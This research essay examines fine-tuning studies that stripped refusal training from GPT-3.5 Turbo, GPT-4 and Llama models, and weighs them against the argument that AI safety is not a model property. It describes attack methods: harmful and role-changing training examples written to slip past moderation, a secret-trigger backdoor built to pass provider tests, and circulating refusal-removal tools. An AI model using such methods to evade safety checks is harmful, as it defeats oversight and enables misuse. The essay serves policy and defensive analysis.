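# Fine-tuning fragility and the argument that AI safety is not a model property

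## Models, safeguards and the two groups at Princeton

In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published an essay called *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether an AI model is safe by examining the model alone, and that defences against misuse must therefore be mainly outside it. Misuse here means harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool, as distinct from harm that starts with the model's own behaviour. Five months earlier a Princeton-led team had reported experiments that seem to support this argument. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, on ten examples for less than 20 cents made it comply with most of the harmful requests in their test.

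The experiments concern how easily a safeguard can be removed, while the essay is mostly about what a safeguard could achieve even if it remained in place. Knowing what the safeguard consists of helps show how far the experiments bear on the essay's argument.

### How a model gets its refusals

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The developer sets these numbers in stages. During pre-training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. The model gains most of its abilities at this stage, including some its developer may not want it to have. A later, much smaller stage turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and keeps to certain rules.

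Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, belongs to the later stage. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or they may have people compare its answers and then reward the kind that people preferred, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Peter Henderson, one of the experimenters, described the usual result for a general audience in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). A user asks for something harmful and gets an apology and a statement that an AI language model cannot do that.

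Refusal training usually leaves a model's underlying knowledge in place, as the experimenters inferred from their results. The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fine-tuned models answered many kinds of harmful request they had not been trained on. Fine-tuning seems to have uncovered behaviour that was already present.

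That extra training is fine-tuning: further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its parameters. A business might fine-tune a general model so that it works as a tutor for schoolchildren. Each example consists of standing instructions *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the trainer wants. If θ stands for the finished model's parameters and Δθ for the change to them, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

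Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the wanted answer, so the sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. The sum covers only the new examples and has no term for how the model behaved before. The model therefore keeps refusing a request only if fitting the new data happens not to change that refusal, or if the trainer takes separate steps to preserve it. This helps explain why the team also saw refusals weaken, though less, after training on ordinary, harmless data.

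Who can do this to a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also call a model open when its weights are widely available, whether or not the developer publishes the training data or code. They stress that release is irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that people already hold. By default, the developer also does not observe what people do with those copies.

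Customers can still alter some closed models, because several developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the altered model without holding its parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model offered this way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), DeepSeek and Meta had released the weights of their leading models as of July 2025, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not. But Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and Google offered it for Gemini 2.0 Flash and had also released the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

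### Three places for a protection

A model-level safeguard lies in the model's parameters. The main example is refusal training; another is removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A provider-level safeguard is something the model's host runs around it, such as a filter on requests and answers, account monitoring, or a ban. A downstream defence operates where harm would occur, such as an email filter, a software patch, or the screening of DNA orders by the firms that make the DNA. The boundaries are not always clear. For example, many filters are also language models, but they count as provider-level safeguards because the host chooses to run them and anyone with a private copy of the main model can leave them out.

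Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example, the phishing email, shows how the three differ. A fraudster who wants to steal passwords from a company's staff might ask a chatbot for a short, friendly message reminding a colleague that a project is due on Friday and that the draft is at the attached link.

Refusal training will probably stop a scammer who tells the model what his message is for, but if he leaves that out, his request is word for word what an honest manager might type. The fraud is in the web page that the message links to, which the model never receives.

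The provider has more information than the model. It may see in its logs that one account has requested three hundred such reminders in the names of forty different managers. It can then suspend the account or, after an attack comes to light, trace the messages back to it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such detection much easier than building judgement into the model, since an analyst can examine an account's whole history and sometimes the attack itself. They concede that developers had published very little about how well their monitoring worked.

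When the email arrives, the company's mail system scans it and checks the link against a list of known malicious addresses. This check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Email is a favourable case for downstream defence because developers have had a couple of decades to improve such scanners. Other harms have no equally mature filter.

If the fraudster downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes its refusals away and runs it on his own computer, the only remaining safeguards are those in the mail system. Renting the altered model from a hosting company would restore some provider-level protection. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosts know which models their customers run and could help developers with monitoring. Fine-tuning a closed model through its provider's service may also remove the refusals, but the provider can still inspect the uploaded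 examples and everything the customer does afterwards. Losing a model-level safeguard therefore matters more in settings where fewer other safeguards remain.

### Two readings of one slogan

"Safety is not a model property" can mean two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The claim that AI safety is not a model property can mean that safety does not last in the parameters. If a developer publishes test results showing that a model refuses dangerous requests, and somebody then trains the model a little further, the results no longer describe the copy in use. A developer who took this seriously would also run a worst-case fine-tuning test, which measures before release how dangerous the model becomes when trained for harmful tasks. The removal argument starts from this reading and concludes that society must prepare for models without safeguards because people can cheaply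 remove them.

The slogan can also mean that nobody can judge safety from the model alone. According to this context argument, whether a request is harmful often depends on facts unavailable to the model, so even an intact safeguard cannot determine it. The model may write the phishing email even though its refusal training is fully intact.

The two arguments are independent. The removal argument depends on the state of engineering. If researchers achieved complete tamper resistance, meaning that a model-level safeguard survived every deliberate change to the parameters, the argument would lose its premise, at least for new models, but the fraudster would still get his email. If a model had reliable information about who is asking and what is behind the link, that would answer much of the context argument, but the owner of a copy could still train the refusals out. The force of the context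 argument also varies with the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves exempt material such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it.

Their March 2024 essay relies on the second reading. They call jailbreaks and similar tricks "potentially fixable" and say they are concerned with a more fundamental problem, misuse that breaches no safeguard at all. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a December 2023 essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, relies on the first reading and takes the ease of fine-tuning as a premise. Narayanan and Kapoor have thus used both arguments, and refuting one does not refute the other.

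Outside AI, the second reading is old and fairly uncontroversial. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that safety engineers traditionally assess a product for the setting in which people will use it. A humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where frail residents move unpredictably, but in a factory it may mainly need a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. Car makers have a standard procedure for assessing a component apart from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover every way someone might install it. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor. The parallel is imperfect, since this tradition developed around failures and accidents, and the March essay is about people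 who intend harm.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply, took the slogan as a claim about where to intervene and argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Stated that mildly, its position is not far from that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said that aligning models was not useless. The two sides disagree about how far safety can rely on the model.

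### The people and their joint papers

Xiangyu Qi, a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton, shared lead authorship of the 2023 paper with Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech. Qi's adviser, Prateek Mittal, supervised the work with Henderson, who was still finishing a doctorate in computer science at Stanford when the paper appeared in October 2023. Henderson already had a law degree and was about to take up a post in computer science and public affairs at Princeton. The other authors came from Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Vienna that May.

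Narayanan and Kapoor came to the subject from policy. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* recounts that they organised a workshop in September 2023 and then wrote a brief on open models with three Stanford groups. The workshop took place before the fine-tuning paper was out, so their interest in open models cannot have begun with that paper. Henderson and colleagues, who ran the fine-tuning experiments, also gave policy advice. In January 2024 they advised policymakers to concentrate on "overseeing downstream use", sharing information and reducing risk, and to worry less about whether a model was open or closed. They also wanted much more investment in safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

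The author lists of two papers from 2024 show that the groups overlap. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dated 27 February, has 25 authors, including Kapoor, Narayanan, Lazar and Henderson, who was by then listed at Princeton, but not Qi or Mittal. The paper is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible, and the March essay draws on it directly. In one sentence, the paper cites Narayanan and his co-authors for the point that users can fine-tune alignment away in open models, and Qi's team for the point that similar problems arise when closed models allow fine-tuning.

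The second paper, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), appeared that May. It also has 25 authors, including Narayanan and all seven from the fine-tuning experiments, but not Kapoor. It separates safety, which is about harm that a system does to its surroundings, often by accident, from security, which is about protecting the system against attackers. The difference affects how to count failures. If a fault occurs by chance once in a million uses, an attacker who controls the trigger can cause it every time, so a low average failure rate in ordinary use gives little assurance against attack. By this measure, refusal training reduces accidental harm but remains weak against determined attackers. This is close to the thesis of the December 2023 essay, which the paper cites alongside the experiments. But the paper also calls for work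 on defending the refusals themselves against attack. The March essay, which Narayanan also signed, puts its emphasis elsewhere.

Three people are on both lists: Narayanan, Henderson and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Shared papers from 2024 show that the groups knew and used each other's work by then. They cannot show what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind in December 2023, before either paper came out, so it is unclear whether the experiments influenced the argument or gave its authors a new citation for a view they already held.

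The argument may be sound on one reading and not on the other. Experiments can confirm or refute the claim that safeguards can be removed cheaply. The claim that safety depends on context has to be tested separately for each type of harm.

The same worry about removable safeguards has led people to opposite policy conclusions. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar concluded that society should defend the places that attackers might target. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposed limits on the open release of the most powerful models, so that malicious actors would have no chance to remove their safeguards. The case for open weights and the case for stronger safeguards can both start from those ten training examples, which may not establish either.

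## What the fine-tuning experiments showed

The ten-example result comes from a larger set of experiments in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one closed model and one open-weight model on three kinds of data: openly harmful examples, examples that look harmless but give the model a new role, and ordinary datasets used to make models more helpful. The share of harmful requests that each model answered rose in every case, by between about 12 and 90 percentage points.

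### The models and the test

The closed model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers fine-tuning it could choose only the examples and the number of passes over them. The open-weight model was Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has 7 billion parameters and is the smallest chat model in Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family. Meta had already trained it to refuse harmful requests. The team followed Meta's instructions for fine-tuning it. They assumed an attacker who could choose the training data but had to use the standard training method, because anyone who attacks a closed model through fine-tuning has the same limits.

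To measure the damage, the team assembled 330 harmful requests, separate from the harmful training examples, with 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. The categories range from plainly dangerous ones, such as malware and child abuse, to ordinary activities that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The team left out three prohibited uses, including medical diagnosis and legal advice, because the unaltered models already answered most of those requests.

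GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did the marking. For each answer it received the company's policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide that runs from 1 to 5. An answer gets 1 if the model refuses or steers the conversation elsewhere, and 5 if it fulfils the request completely. The harmfulness rate H is the share of fives:

H = (number of answers with a score of 5) / 330

A partly harmful answer with a score of 4 counts the same as a refusal. The team also reported average scores, which moved in the same direction.

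Qi and colleagues checked the marking by having four of the paper's authors score 400 answers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with the dividing line at 3. The harmfulness rate puts the line at 5, so neither figure tests it exactly. The check gives good reason to trust large differences, but less reason to trust a difference of a few points.

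The team also tested the models on a public set of 520 harmful requests and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. After training on 100 harmful examples, both models' compliance rates rose from below 1% to at least 85%. This method is cruder than GPT-4's scoring. In one case, a model asked for an article linking vaccines to autism wrote one concluding that there is no link. The phrase check classed the answer as harmful, while GPT-4 gave it a harmfulness score of 1.

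### Three kinds of training data

The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates differ slightly because the team used different system prompts with different datasets. For each dataset, they used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
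| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 role-changing examples, longest training | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Each openly harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. The team took them from a dataset that Anthropic had published for research on testing models. After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully answered 293 of the 330 requests, up from 6, and larger sets made little further difference. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed somewhat more examples. The ten-example run on Llama adjusted its parameters only five times, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples to train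 a model for safety. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that refusal training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

OpenAI screened the examples that customers uploaded, but to the team's knowledge its screening caught none of the 100 harmful ones. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers in those examples. The team's GPT-4 judge gave them all the top score for harm, so better screening was possible even then.

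The second experiment was designed to get past such screening. The team wrote ten examples by hand, without toxic or sensitive words, that taught the model to regard itself as a different and fully obedient assistant. Neither the moderation tools nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The effect depended heavily on how long the training ran, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3% in one of the shorter runs. The standing instructions about the model's new role cannot explain the result alone, because the unaltered models received the same instructions and scored zero.

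The third experiment involved no attacker and used datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, general collections of instructions and good answers that many developers have used to train models. The team also used LLaVA-Instruct, for which it joined Llama to a component that processes images. The harmfulness rate rose in all five combinations of model and dataset, although it stayed far below the levels that training on harmful examples produced. Departing from Meta's recommended training settings tended to weaken safety further, but making more passes over the same data did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. The team suspected that the longer training had also made the model worse at answering harmful requests.

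Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in all of these combinations. This could reflect gaps in the original refusal training or the text the models were first trained on. The team also offered two possible causes for the overall weakening of refusals. A model may forget earlier training as it learns something new, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Or training a model to be more helpful may conflict directly with training it to refuse.

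The size of the accidental safety loss is less certain than that of the deliberate one. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful responses to only 5.2% of the 520 requests in the public set, about a third of its rate on the team's own test. After training on harmful examples, results were similar on both tests. A firm that builds a school tutor should worry about either figure, because it may not know that anything changed. An attacker would have little reason to use ordinary data unless screening blocked everything else.

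### Willingness and capability

These experiments measured whether a model would answer, not whether its answers were correct, let anyone do something they couldn't do before, or would lead to harm.

A score of 5 means GPT-4 rated an answer as fully meeting the request. Nobody ran the malware or tried the instructions, so a confident recipe with an error that made it useless could still score 5 if GPT-4 did not detect the error. Qi and colleagues argued that the rates reflect quality, because the scoring guide requires an answer to fulfil the request, not just avoid refusing it. They also found some of the output realistic, including working links to explicit websites. But they called their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and left the harm's realism, practicality and magnitude to later work with experts in each field.

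The rate also gives every category equal weight, so writing campaign leaflets raises it as much as writing working malware. The 88.8% figure therefore describes how thoroughly the company's rules stopped applying, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model became.

The team checked whether the fine-tuned models could still do ordinary work. On MT-Bench, which rates general conversational ability from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning, 7.46 after 100 harmful examples, 6.62 after the role-changing examples and 6.68 after Alpaca. Llama-2-70b-chat, the largest model of its family, scored 6.86. On seven legal tasks, the version trained on harmful examples did better than the original when it had to write freely and worse when it had to pick an answer. Asked for ten relevant copyright cases, it named real ones, while the original model gave hypothetical ones.

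So an attacker would keep most of the model's existing capabilities, which matters for the removal argument. Ten examples are enough to stop a model from refusing to explain a subject, but too few to teach it that subject. If pre-training never gave the model a reliable account of how to make a particular weapon, removing its refusals would leave it willing to answer but still without that knowledge. Adding the knowledge would take much more relevant data, and a worst-case fine-tuning test can check for this possibility, among others.

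In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that a model can become more willing to answer unsafe requests without its answers becoming much more harmful. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on the Dolly dataset and measured the toxicity of their answers to requests for hate speech. Mistral-7B's answers became more toxic on average, and the worst were highly toxic. Llama-3.2-1B complied with more unsafe requests as training went on, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed much less. In one case, the automated judge counted a response as fulfilling the request, but the researchers considered the response essentially harmless.

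### The remedies the team tried

The remedy Qi and colleagues tested most fully was mixing refusals into the training data. A provider can add harmful requests paired with proper refusals to every customer's fine-tuning job. When the training data included 100 harmful examples, adding 100 refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the ten role-changing examples, adding ten refusals lowered it from 87.3% to 13.0%.

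Mixing in refusals helped least with ordinary data. Adding 250 refusals to Alpaca reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%. The model never returned to its original rate. The team expected this because the original model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the remedy was a much simpler kind of training. A person with a private copy of an open-weight model can also leave the refusals out.

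A provider could also test each altered model before releasing it to the customer. To show how an attacker might defeat that test, the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a secret phrase. The altered model scored 63.3% with the phrase but only 4.2% without it, close enough to the original's 1.8% that the model would probably pass the test.

The legal measures they discussed have a similar weakness. A licence for an open-weight model could require anyone who releases an altered version to run safety checks first, but somebody has to find and pursue the people who ignore it. If a customer removes a safeguard and someone is harmed, the customer's fine-tuning may free the original developer from legal responsibility, and the team doubted whether anyone would be liable under the law as it stood.

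### Newer tests of ordinary fine-tuning

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now old models. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still found that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, though most of the models they named were released in 2023 or 2024.

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Every combination complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original model did. But the results varied with the seed. Llama trained on the same data in the same way might comply with 73% or 82% of the requests. Many studies report only one run, so small differences between their results may be due to the seed alone.

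The same team tested whether the data or further training itself weakens refusals. They kept the questions in both datasets but replaced the original answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own, then trained Llama on those. Its refusals weakened far less, so the likely cause is something new in the content or format of the original data.

Other teams have reported the effect with more specialised data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker refusals in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and classifying opinions as positive or negative. It attributes the change to forgetting and finds that refusals weaken further when harmful examples are mixed in. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*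 (2026) extends the finding to language models that process sound.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic recent result. They used the 330-request test that Qi's team built and started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers. After the models were trained on only 100 harmless examples, their rate of unsafe answers rose to as much as 85.7%, while their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

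Their explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. To test it, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of the model's parameters. Take N harmful requests, and let gᵢ be the gradient for request i, a list of numbers that gives the direction and rate at which changing the parameters would change the log-probability of the right refusal. The measure of sensitivity is

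λ = max over v of (1/N) Σᵢ (v · gᵢ)²

where v is any direction of length 1 in which the parameters could move. A large λ means that there is some direction in which even a small step changes the refusals a lot. In part of the model's last layer, λ rose 11.2-fold for refusals after the harmless training. The corresponding figure for correct answers to the science questions rose only about 1.2-fold.

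Guo and colleagues also found that an internal signal for refusing was still present in the altered model, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without any training. These results fit the idea that refusal training changes a model's willingness to answer and leaves most of its knowledge intact.

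Studies disagree somewhat about which harmless examples weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work that selected ordinary examples resembling harmful data in the model's internal calculations and found that they weaken refusals. Guo's team compared examples selected this way with random ones and with examples that should have been the safest, and all three did comparable damage. The findings could both be right if examples that resemble harmful data are enough to weaken refusals but other examples can do so too. In that case, a business could not solve the problem by removing a few bad examples from its data.

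The 85.7% figure may not apply to commercial models. Guo's team did the refusal training themselves, and a large developer's refusals may hold up better. Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta trained, reached only 16.1% on the same requests after a full pass over Alpaca. The effect has had the same direction in many small and medium-sized models, but comparable public results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so its size in those models is an open question.

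### What the researchers concluded, and what they advised

Qi and colleagues concluded that refusal training works reasonably well when people can only send requests to a model, but doesn't cover cases where they can also train it. They considered the money spent on refusals "largely moot" without some protection at the fine-tuning stage. They applied the same reasoning to a 2023 US legislative proposal that would have licensed models based on pre-release tests.

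This is the main premise of the removal argument, but the team did not argue that safety lies outside the model. They asked for more research into safeguards that are hard to remove, which would keep protection in the model's parameters if it succeeded. They also wanted providers to screen data, add refusals and audit the results. They expected each measure to make misuse harder without preventing it.

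In a policy brief published through Stanford HAI in January 2024, Henderson and colleagues used these findings to dispute OpenAI's argument that models such as GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider rules out dangerous uses and takes reasonable precautions. They argued that selling fine-tuning brings the risk profile of closed models closer to that of open ones, because customers can remove the safeguards from either kind just as easily and cheaply.

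This claim is well supported for model-level safeguards in 2023. If anything, the closed model was more vulnerable. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 88.8%, compared with 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. But elsewhere the brief makes a broader claim of "the same risks", which the experiments do not show because they leave out the provider-level safeguards that remain after the refusals are gone. Henderson and colleagues listed output filters among the possible remedies and said closed models might become easier to protect in future, with some loss of privacy for customers.

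They first recommended that providers warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They also wanted policymakers to encourage companies to share their safety methods, so that customers could restore refusals after fine-tuning. Finally, they asked for guidelines and legal protection for researchers who test models this way, after finding that some had published detailed attack instructions and links to malicious websites with their results.

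This overlaps with the call to move defences downstream. On both views, the original developer's refusals are not enough, and the line between open and closed models matters less than policymakers had assumed. But the two groups mean different things by "downstream". When Henderson and colleagues advised governments to oversee downstream use, they were mainly concerned with the firms and individuals who adapt and deploy a model. Narayanan and Kapoor mean the places where an attack lands, such as a company's mail system. None of the brief's recommendations would fund a better email scanner or the screening of DNA orders.

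The brief's recommendations suit the accidental loss of safeguards much better than deliberate removal. A school-software firm that is warned about the problem can test its tutor and restore the refusals, whereas a fraudster would learn from the same warning only that his plan will work. Against the fraudster, Henderson and colleagues would have to rely on the provider's controls or on more durable refusals, neither of which they considered foolproof. A mail scanner does not need his cooperation, but the experiments did not test how often it would catch him.

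## The argument from removable safeguards

About two months after Qi and colleagues released their results, Narayanan and colleagues argued that nobody should have relied on refusal training to stop a determined attacker. Findings like these, which showed how easily attackers could get around a model's training, had made many people fear that safety methods were falling behind and that society might need drastic measures such as a pause in AI development. The three authors accepted the findings but thought the alarm was misplaced. In their view, refusal training is good at keeping ordinary users from accidental harm, but it was never a workable defence against people with skill or money.

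They used "model alignment" to mean methods that change how the model itself behaves, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, and excluded filters that run on a separate model. They also accepted that changes to pre-training might be more robust, though these could perhaps impair some legitimate uses. Their argument therefore covers only some safeguards, which matters when the evidence comes from commercial services that combine refusal training with filters.

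### The steps of the argument

Narayanan and colleagues begin with the strongest attackers. A government that wants a model to find unknown flaws in software can train its own, at a cost that is falling quickly, so ChatGPT's refusals don't stop it. A scammer or a terrorist group can't train its own model, but with even a small budget it can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight one, and such altered models were already public.

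"AI safety is not a model property" argues that banning new open-weight models would not cut off the supply of models without safeguards, even if every government agreed to the ban and enforced it. The models already released would still be in circulation, and the essay judges them "more than sufficient for harmful applications like disinformation and scams", because these attackers do not need the best model available. It concludes that society must prepare for models without safeguards and defend the places where people would use them, which are social media for disinformation and the code itself for software flaws.

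This conclusion makes a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that society must prepare for models without safeguards, which follows if even one useful model is in circulation and somebody can alter it. The bold claim is that we must "instead" defend the attackers' targets, and that model alignment is "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has a small budget. The bold claim holds only if no such attacker wants something that the safeguarded models can do and the altered ones can't.

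### Which research the authors had in mind

Narayanan and colleagues connect their essay to the fine-tuning experiments in one sentence. After discussing open models, they add that "recent research suggests" attackers can fine-tune away the alignment of closed models too, but they don't name the research. At least two papers that fit the description had been released by 2 December 2023, when Lazar (2023) announced the essay in *AI Snake Oil post on Model Alignment*.

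The Princeton-led paper covered GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) came out in November from the University of Illinois and Stanford. The researchers trained GPT-4 on 340 examples and tested it on 59 requests, nearly all of which the original model had refused. The share of answers that one of the researchers judged harmful rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, no score fell by more than about three percentage points. The team put the total cost at under $245, which included an estimated price for fine-tuning GPT-4 because OpenAI did not yet generally offer it. OpenAI added some filtering after the team reported the problem, but their training examples still passed it.

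The essay's wording and date fit either paper, and the authors may have meant both. Their reading list doesn't show which they meant, since for research on the brittleness of alignment it lists overviews by Shayne Longpre and Nathan Lambert.

For scams and disinformation, the conclusion would hold without the sentence, because an attacker who can alter an open-weight model doesn't need to alter a closed one. The wider set of findings mattered more, because it had caused the alarm the authors were responding to. The record doesn't support a stronger claim about Princeton's influence.

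Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* concluded from the new research that most arguments for requiring safety in open releases were nearly dead, and it urged developers to keep releasing weights. That recommendation needs a further premise, because someone who thinks a model is dangerous could take the failure of its safeguards as a reason to keep it closed. In the December essay, Narayanan and colleagues took no position on whether developers should release more models.

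### Altered models in circulation

The premise about small budgets was sound when they wrote it, even for a much larger model than the one Qi's team used. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports undoing the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

By 2026 an attacker needed little money to remove a model's safeguards. Financial Times reporters removed those of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of the software they used told them that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. Separately, the US broadcaster NPR reported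 in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 models altered with one recent technique, compared with about 600 in 2024.

The 3,500 models and 13 million downloads are the developer's own figures. The two counts of models probably overlap, so adding them would count some models twice. One person may download many versions, and many versions may come from the same original model.

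The counts are also a poor measure of harm. NPR's examples of use include pornography, an Islamic State supporter who claimed to have researched explosives, and advice on a crime forum about making scam calls. Its sources named legitimate uses too, such as cybersecurity research. Nobody has a good estimate of how common each use is, because people run these models in private.

Even so, the counts leave little doubt that an attacker can get a model without refusals. Narayanan and colleagues imagined a criminal who pays someone to do the fine-tuning, but he can now download an already altered model. Often that model won't have been made by ordinary fine-tuning. A research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security reports that models altered with the newer technique outnumber those altered in other ways on Hugging Face.

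The spread of altered versions also supports the premise that nobody can recall a released model. The developer of the removal software told NPR he was working to keep it available in case hosting sites took down the altered models.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. Restrictions on models already released therefore look futile, but the decision to release the next one becomes more serious. For this reason, FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that society must agree on an acceptable level of risk before developers of future open-weight models exceed it. Narayanan and colleagues can correctly reply that a ban on new releases would not stop scams, but the strength of that reply depends on their claim about what existing models can do.

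### How good a model the attacker needs

The claim that existing models suffice is easy to accept for scams and disinformation. A fraudulent email has to be fluent and plausible, and open models could already write one in 2023, so a scammer loses very little when a newer closed model refuses.

The terrorist group seeking bomb instructions is a harder case. Narayanan and colleagues group it with the scammer as a weak attacker with a small budget, but when they say that existing models are good enough, they mention only disinformation and scams. They offer no evidence that the same is true of bombs. Even without refusals, an older model may give incomplete or incorrect instructions.

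Software attacks show the difficulty most clearly. The essay treats the search for unknown flaws as the work of well-funded attackers who can train their own models. But a criminal gang that can't train a leading model may also want to find such flaws. According to NPR, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in 2026, and security researchers thought that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws might still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. Until open models catch up, the gang has a reason to want a closed model, and the safeguards around that model affect whether the gang can use it.

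The essay does not account for an attacker who needs the best model and cannot build one. Safeguards can at least delay this attacker until an open model reaches the same level. How useful the delay is depends on the harm. Software companies can use it to patch their code, but delaying the spread of knowledge about weapons helps less if nobody builds defences in the meantime.

Narayanan and colleagues would probably answer that he can break the safeguards on the closed model instead. In his case, their argument depends on their sentence about closed models, which is otherwise a side remark. Their advice not to "put any stock in model alignment" against catastrophic risks also depends on that sentence, and a footnote extends the advice to AI systems that might turn against people.

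### The price of breaking a hosted model

Attackers could use fine-tuning services to weaken a model's safeguards, though providers could make this harder. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) found that OpenAI's filter blocked harmful training data for GPT-4 but let harmless data through, and that training on the harmless data raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. *Illusory Safety* reports that in early 2025 the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune also complied with most harmful requests after such an attack.

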